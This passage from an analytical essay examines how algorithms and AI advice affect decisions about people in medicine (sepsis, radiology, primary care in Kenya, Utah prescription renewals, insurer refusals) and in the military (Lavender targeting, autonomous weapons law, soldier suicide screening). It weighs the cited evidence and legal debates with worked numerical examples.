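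This suggests replacing the chat window with a form that combines both lists and asks the doctor to strike out what the patient doesn't need. The study didn't test such a form, and its scoring would overstate the form's benefits, because the specialists rated medical harm and ignored cost. The automatic grader also tended to count an action as missing if a plan only implied it, which probably lowers the scores of doctors who write short notes.

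Pairing doctors with machines looks more promising in intensive care. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide how much fluid and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure to give. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a system that compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that following the system would have led to better outcomes than the doctors' own decisions, but that this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

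They then gave complex cases to 228 critical-care physicians. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

| What the physician saw | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

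Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the system that made it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same drug with less fluid. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which adjusting a forecast took less skill than correctly reversing one. These physicians also did better than those without advice, but that difference could be chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence for keeping doctors involved than for giving them the system. A hospital that looked only at the system's average performance would have overlooked the patients who most needed a doctor.

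### What happens to patients

Trials that use written cases can't show whether patients get better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 real scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists in one American hospital system. Software moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and highlighted the suspicious spot. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the software's findings in the first year and 12 per cent in the second. Patient death rates hardly changed.

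Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking it properly. Suppose one scan in five shows a clot, and the software matches the average accuracy reported for such systems, finding 88 per cent of clots and clearing 86 per cent of scans without one. In 1,000 scans it would flag 176 real clots and 112 false ones, so 39 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Radiologists who rejected only 12 per cent of the flags would accept most of the false alarms and put people without clots on blood thinners. If this hospital's software is much more accurate than average, 12 per cent could be about right. The hospital could find out by having radiologists reread a random sample of scans without seeing the flags.

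Doctors may also lose skill when software does part of their work. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who checked patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. They found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly.

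The best evidence on patients' health comes from Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. An OpenAI model checks an officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Many of these researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

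Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial with 103 officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Experts who read a sample of the notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool.

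Better decisions on paper may have had little effect because about 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts judged 92 per cent of 1,000 of the most serious warnings definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases. In 72 per cent, the experts thought the officer's response was unjustified. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

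The Kenyan tool and the systems in the first two diagnosis trials ran on versions of GPT-4, which is far behind the leading models of late 2026. Better models should give better advice, but that advice won't help patients if their doctors don't read it.

### Prescribing without a doctor

Utah is testing prescription renewals with less involvement from doctors. In January 2026 the state allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians check the system's output for the first 250 patients. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the legal requirements that would have blocked the programme, and that the federal drug regulator has signalled it won't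 intervene.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. In April it demanded that the state shut the programme down immediately, but the state kept it running (Medical Economics, 2026). In October Utah went further and let an AI system write first prescriptions for acne, though a doctor must review every case (WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026).

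Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The remaining task is to check whether anything has changed. A woman who has become pregnant may need to stop taking a common type of blood-pressure drug that can harm the fetus. A system can catch this by routinely asking about pregnancy. If it doesn't ask, her pregnancy is a broken-leg case, a decisive fact that the system doesn't take into account.

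In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians worked for Doctronic. Because doctors were still reviewing the system's work, these results don't show how it performs alone. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how many of the renewals they disagreed with would have been dangerous.

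Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. But some people run out of medicine while they wait for an appointment, so a fair test would compare hospital visits and missed doses among patients with and without access to the system.

### When the best forecast doesn't settle the treatment

Suppose a man with advanced cancer can have chemotherapy or only palliative care, which treats his symptoms. An excellent model predicts how many good and bad months he would have with each. A bad month is one he spends mostly in bed or in pain.

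| Treatment | Good months | Bad months | Value if a bad month is worth half a good one | Value if it is worth a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Palliative care | 7 | 2 | 8 | 7.4 |

Compared with palliative care, chemotherapy gives the patient five more months of life, but with three fewer good months and eight more bad ones. Ranking chemotherapy first because it extends his life would assume that he wants that trade-off. Even with a forecast this accurate, no amount of data about other patients can determine whether he should accept it.

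In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall discussed Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. She argued that if designers fix the values behind a ranking and don't display them, medicine could move back towards doctors deciding what is good for their patients. She wanted "value-flexible" systems, which would record each patient's priorities and rank the options accordingly. She thought AI used this way could lead to more discussion of patients' values than many patients get now.

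Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall had blamed machine learning in general for the design of one product, and that machine learning could make treatment more personal. He also argued that a ranking is only advice and leaves the decision to the doctor and patient. His points about machine learning are compatible with her proposal, but his argument about advice underestimates how much a recommendation can influence people. In the sepsis experiment, recommending a single treatment raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that treatment from 8 to 27 per cent, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. A frightened patient is even less equipped than a physician to question the top-ranked treatment.

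A value-flexible system still has to find out what the patient values. Asking whether he would give up three good months for eight bad ones would work better than asking him to rate a bad month from 0 to 1, because few people could give a number they would stand by next week. His answer may also depend on something outside the table. If his daughter is getting married in eleven months, he may care mainly about his chance of being alive and well enough to go. A language model can use that information to request the right forecast, as a good doctor would. The patient should then be able to see how his answer changed the ranking, in case the system misinterpreted it or he changes his mind.

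Relatives usually speak for an unconscious patient, but David Shalowitz and colleagues found in a 2006 review that relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed predicting those wishes from what similar people want. Brian Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model could predict them from the patient's own writings and past choices. This would avoid relying on other people's preferences, though the patient's records may not mention treatments such as ventilation. Both kinds of prediction could help a family that is unsure, but neither is a reason for hospitals to stop asking patients what they want while they can still answer.

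### Insurers' algorithms

An insurer has to decide whether a treatment meets the terms of the policy, and even an accurate forecast can mislead it. Suppose a tool correctly predicts that half of patients like the 86-year-old woman in the nursing home can go home by day 17. If the insurer stops paying for all of them that day, it stops too early for the other half, so somebody has to check whether she is ready to leave.

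The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict say that staff weren't free to depart from the tool's predictions. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool wanted nursing-home stays kept within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which would be about four hours for a 17-day stay. A 2024 Senate committee report found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating its reviews. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that the tool caused the rise.

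The patients also allege that nH Predict is wrong 90 per cent of the time, because about nine in ten appealed refusals are reversed. That doesn't establish the error rate for all refusals, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The health research organisation KFF calculated that private Medicare plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these refusals and won 81.7 per cent of the appeals. That means about 306,000 refusals, roughly one in ten, were reversed, sometimes because the doctor sent better paperwork. Nobody knows how many of the 2.8 million refusals that weren't appealed were wrong.

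Courts have so far ruled mainly on which claims can proceed. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving the contract claims. A second case concerns Cigna. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's software compared claims with a list of approved tests for each diagnosis, and that Cigna's doctors then signed off on refusals in batches. Over two months they refused more than 300,000 claims, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna answered that the process covered simple, inexpensive tests that patients had already had, so it didn't deny anyone care. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue, reasoning that an algorithm can't make the decision if the plan promises that a medical director will.

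Neither ruling settles what happened to any patient, but the Cigna case shows that the dispute may depend little on accuracy. Even if software matches a test to a list correctly, a patient can still complain that the insurer promised her a doctor's judgement and didn't provide it.

Federal guidance from 2024 is similar for private Medicare plans. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but before it stops paying, it has to look at the patient's condition at the time and can't rely on the prediction alone.

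### Sixty refusals an hour

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software to approve requests and prepare files. The Act doesn't cover private Medicare plans or the many large employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so it would not protect the woman in the nursing home.

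The Act also sets no minimum time for a review. A physician who signs 60 refusals an hour has a minute for each, which could be enough to see that a patient had the same scan last week but not to read a nursing-home record. The Act requires the physician to consider the patient's circumstances, so signing without opening the file breaks it. It is less clear whether a physician who relies on an AI summary complies. If the summary leaves out the two flights of stairs to a patient's flat, the physician hasn't considered her circumstances, even if he read the summary carefully.

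Insurers have a reason to hurry reviews, because faster reviews require fewer physicians. An insurer with 3,000 proposed refusals a week needs 15 full-time physicians if a proper review takes 12 minutes, but fewer than two if each review takes one minute. A regulator could check compliance by comparing how long each file was open with the file's length, and by asking independent doctors to decide a random sample of refused cases from the original records.

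If software can approve requests but a physician must decide every proposed refusal, a request is refused only when the software proposes refusal and the physician agrees. In the earlier benefits-office example, this rule prevented three quarters of the wrongful refusals because the caseworker judged each claim independently. Patients get this protection only if the physician actually reviews the proposed refusals, because a physician who signs whatever the software proposes prevents no wrongful refusals.

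## The military: targeting people and assessing soldiers

Armed forces use algorithms in decisions about people in three ways. Some systems propose people as targets, and an officer approves or rejects each proposal. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further approval once someone has activated them. Other tools assess an army's own soldiers, for example by screening them for depression. Campaigners and diplomats mostly argue about autonomous weapons, but Israel's Lavender system only proposes targets. It reportedly scores Gaza residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

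*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include some that contain no AI. A landmine counts, because it explodes when someone steps on it and nobody chooses the victim. The definition excludes a drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has picked, as well as software that only advises. Militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene.

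### What an attacker has to judge

The law of war requires three judgements before an attack. *Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objects. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and so are soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Precautions* include checking the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

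Even distinction depends on more than recognising what a camera shows. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him as a fighter if he is taking the weapons to the enemy, but not if he means to sell them for his own profit. Some governments treat a white flag as a surrender, and others treat it as a request to talk.

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC concludes that she must judge in advance every strike it could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is feasible for a weapon that attacks only warships in a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. It is much harder for a weapon that attacks lorries, because a lorry carrying troops may be carrying families an hour later.

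### One strike, worked through

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a workshop next to a block of flats. The workshop repairs rocket launchers, and her staff estimate that destroying it would cut rocket fire on her troops by a fifth for a month. They give her three options.

| Option | Chance of destroying the workshop | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at night | 95% | 6 |
| Small bomb at night | 80% | 2 |
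| Small bomb at midday, when most residents are out | 80% | 0.5 |

Everything in the table is a forecast, and so is the estimate about rocket fire. Software may well improve them by modelling how a wall collapses or counting who is at home at midday. According to the forecasts, a small bomb is as likely to succeed at midday as at night and would kill fewer people then, so if she can wait, the duty of precaution rules out using it at night.

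To choose between the other two options, she has to weigh lives against military advantage. Let *A* be the largest number of expected civilian deaths she would accept to be certain of destroying the workshop. Taken alone, the large bomb is acceptable if 0.95 × *A* is more than 6, which means *A* is above about 6.3. But compared with the small bomb at midday, it raises the chance of success by only 15 percentage points and expected deaths by 5.5. Choosing it over the small bomb is justified only if *A* is above 5.5 / 0.15, or about 37. A commander who looked only at the large bomb could therefore approve a strike that she would reject after seeing the alternatives.

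Neither the law nor any record of past strikes gives the right value of *A*, and many military lawyers would object to expressing the judgement as a number. But a commander who approves the large bomb has acted as if she had a value for *A*. Averages can also mislead her. Half an expected death might mean one chance in forty that twenty people are sheltering in the basement, in which case she should send someone to check.

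### What officers said about Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an article in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. *The Guardian* published their accounts at the same time. The officers said that the army approved wide use of Lavender's results about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred and finding 90 per cent correct. The ten per cent error rate that others have repeated apparently comes from this check. The checkers would have depended on other intelligence, which may also have been wrong, so the figure measures how often Lavender agreed with that intelligence.

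One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was reportedly whether the target was a man. That would catch the mistake if a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. At 20 seconds each, five officers would need about a week to approve all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked. At half an hour each, they would need nearly two years.

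The officers also said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter and often bombed such men at home because they were easier to find there. A fixed allowance in effect sets *A* in advance for a whole class of targets. A limit can protect civilians if a general must approve any strike above it and someone must still judge each strike below it. If officers treat every strike below the limit as acceptable, they skip the proportionality judgement that the law requires for each attack.

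| Claim | Who made it | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Anonymous officers | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets |
| About 10 per cent were marked wrongly | Anonymous officers | It doesn't use AI to identify militants |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a target | Anonymous officers | Analysts must examine each target independently |
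| Up to 20 civilian deaths were allowed for a junior fighter | Anonymous officers | It assesses each strike individually |
| A targeting system produced 100 targets a day | Aviv Kochavi, former chief of staff, by name | None needed, as he was describing the army's own system |

Kochavi was talking about the 2021 war, and said the army had previously found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, which makes the claim about this allowance the best supported disputed claim. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

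There is much less evidence for the 20 seconds and the error rate. Six officers in similar posts may have described their own unit accurately without knowing what happened in others. The military could settle much of the dispute by letting an independent investigator see its approval logs, which would show how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

### Iraq, Iran, Ukraine and Libya

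American officials have been more open about using such tools. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked its suggestions, and that software for recommending the order of attack or the best weapon often did worse than people. During the war with Iran in March 2026, the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. He didn't say how long they took to decide, which matters because time pressure makes automation bias worse.

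Autonomous weapons are harder to document, because someone who finds a drone's wreckage usually can't tell whether a person chose its last target. Many drones in Ukraine can steer themselves over the final stretch if jamming cuts the radio link, but the pilot has normally picked the target already. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a link to its operator, but the panel didn't establish that it had attacked that way. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026), a Reuters report, mentions growing alarm about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

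### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has more information. It also won't shoot to avenge a dead friend, or ignore evidence that doesn't fit an expectation, as a soldier might.

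Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who don't always behave well. In a 2006 US Army survey of nearly 1,800 soldiers and marines in Iraq, about 10 per cent admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

He also designed a component called an ethical governor, which checks each attack the robot proposes:

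1. If the attack breaks any prohibition in the robot's rules, the governor blocks it.
2. If the robot's orders don't call for attacking this target, the governor blocks it.
3. Otherwise it looks for the weapon and aim that would do the least harm to civilians.
4. If the harm would still be too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

The fourth step needs a value for *A*, which people have to supply beforehand. The governor also relies on the robot's sensors and software. If these misclassify a surrendering man as an attacker, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still let the robot kill him. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may move much like one raising it to fire.

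This objection was stronger in 2009 than it is now. Current models can describe a photograph of a man with his hands up, and might well detect that he is limping. But a small drone has to do this from above, in smoke, with limited computing power, while an enemy tries to deceive it. Armies have published no tests showing how often their weapons recognise surrender in such conditions.

Arkin's comparison also leaves out soldiers who use the same technology. A remote operator isn't in danger either, and could see the robot's warning that the figure in the doorway is a child. If fear causes the unlawful killings, an army can remove much of that fear without letting a machine choose whom to shoot. Arkin could answer that jamming cuts off remote operators and that some attacks happen too fast for them to respond. But these points support using autonomous weapons against incoming missiles more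 than against people.

Soldiers' feelings sometimes protect civilians, too. Some soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government planning a massacre has to worry that its own will refuse. A robot would obey whoever controls its rules, including someone who switches off the governor. A fault in a classifier could also make every robot that runs it repeat a mistake that a frightened soldier would make once.

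Arkin accepts some of this. He has supported a moratorium until the weapons meet a proper standard, and suggests using them only for narrow tasks. But he and the ICRC still disagree about when somebody should check an attack. A commander who activates a weapon at noon can't know who will be on the road an hour later, but software on the weapon might detect them. The ICRC replies that such features don't fulfil her duty to take precautions. Even if that is legally right, the software could still save the people on the road.

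### Too few numbers to compare

Testing Arkin's claim would require error rates for soldiers and machines facing similar targets, and hardly any are public. In 2024 Bloomberg reported results from US Army exercises with Maven, an American system that finds objects in images. Soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time. Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer software is probably much better, but even a perfect score on tanks wouldn't show that a system can tell a fighter from a civilian who carries the same phone.

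How often human officers make mistakes is also uncertain. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2017 and found that one in five had killed a civilian. That was more than 31 times the rate acknowledged by the American-led coalition, whose officers had approved the strikes. An army that counted machine errors carefully but relied on its old records for human errors would make its officers look far more accurate than they were.

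War also has an extreme form of selective labels. The army rarely learns whether the people it decided not to attack were fighters, and it may record the people it killed as fighters without checking. Exercises with actors whose roles are known could provide a fairer comparison of human and machine judgement, provided that an independent body ran them and included surrender, wounds, crowds and deception. Better results still wouldn't resolve the objection that a machine's choice to kill offends dignity or leaves nobody responsible.

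### Who requires what in December 2026

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every case. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version kept the 2012 version's ambiguous wording.

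The ICRC's proposals would allow autonomous missile defence, since they permit autonomous weapons against clearly military objects. Supporters of flexible wording can point out that a ship could be sunk while its crew waits for approval, but the ICRC's proposals would not require that wait. The vague word matters mainly in harder cases, such as a drone that targets people, where outsiders have no standard for saying that a commander used too little judgement.

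The directive doesn't cover autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a stand-alone program that ranks suspects. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons also leaves out such programs, although the general law of war applies to any attack based on their rankings. Official doctrine doesn't yet provide procedures for units that use AI in targeting, so an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers draft ones.

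The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that attack people, and those whose effects users can't predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on time and area and a person able to switch them off. The ICRC notes that bans have worked best when adopted before armies started using a weapon, as with blinding lasers. In August 2026 its president and the UN secretary-general renewed their joint call for binding rules, warning that "the risks have intensified" (ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

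Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, has also tried to set limits. It let the American military use Claude but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use, and a $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but couldn't punish the company with a wider blacklist.

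A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That court doesn't hear appeals from Lin's, so it was ruling on a separate challenge. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) treats the decision as a victory for the Pentagon.

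Both sides had reasonable worries, since an elected government shouldn't have to ask a company's permission to wage war lawfully, and a company shouldn't have to supply a model for a task it thinks the model will do badly. But a contract does little to protect the people a drone might target, because the Pentagon can buy from another company. The Pentagon is also expanding its work on autonomous warfare, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes preparations for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October.

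### The Geneva mandate

The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026 by giving a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and they will decide whether the instrument is binding only after that work ends, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, confirmed the mandate and called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

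About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Farge names the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any of them can block a binding text in 2028 as well.

Some observers therefore want talks elsewhere. Most states took this route with anti-personnel mines, banning them in a separate treaty in 1997 after finding the convention's restrictions too weak. The ICRC credits that treaty with greatly reducing the number of victims, but major military powers, including the United States and Russia, never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those two countries would leave out some of the armies most likely to use such weapons, though it might still make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

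### Assessing an army's own soldiers

Rules about weapons don't cover the tools that armies use to assess their own soldiers. Armies can use some of these tools to find soldiers who need help. Ronald Kessler and colleagues (2015) used US Army records to predict suicide in the year after a soldier left a psychiatric ward. The records covered 53,769 hospital stays and 68 suicides. The 5 per cent of stays with the highest predicted risk preceded 53 per cent of the suicides. That is a strong result, but about 74 of every 75 high-risk stays were not followed by a suicide.

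Whether the army should act on such a score depends on the intervention. At a risk of 1 in 75, an intervention that would prevent the death is worthwhile if a suicide is more than 74 times as bad as intervening needlessly. A phone call from a nurse is easily worthwhile, even if it works only occasionally. Taking away a soldier's job or security clearance does far more harm to the 74 who would not have killed themselves, and might make a suicidal soldier worse.

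In *AIDD, Autonomy, and Military Ethics*, the philosopher Sally Scholz discusses software that looks for signs of depression in people's social media or data from wearable devices. She accepts that it could save lives, and might reduce stigma if the army checked everyone. But soldiers must obey orders and have already given up much of their freedom, and she fears "control creep", in which they get used to constant monitoring. Because the army is both their employer and their health service, it has reasons to define illness narrowly to save money, or to use the same data to look for security risks.

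Scholz expects many soldiers to refuse screening because they fear for their careers, so some who need care won't get it. She thinks consent would have to be opt-in and renewed regularly, though people who are asked too often stop paying attention. She also worries that an army watching individuals for warning signs will overlook shared causes, such as repeated deployments. Doctors properly recognised post-traumatic stress disorder only after they saw how many veterans had it.

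Her boldest argument is that monitoring could weaken the habit of self-reflection, which soldiers need to recognise and refuse an unjust order. She offers no data for this, and severe untreated depression presumably makes self-reflection harder. Her concern about who sees the result is more persuasive, and it applies equally to an army doctor who reports to a soldier's commander. An army could address much of this concern by sending scores only to clinicians, barring their use in promotions and clearances, and letting soldiers see what the software has recorded about them. It should then compare how many soldiers seek help in units with and without the screening, because a tool that finds some depressed soldiers could still do harm if others start hiding their symptoms.
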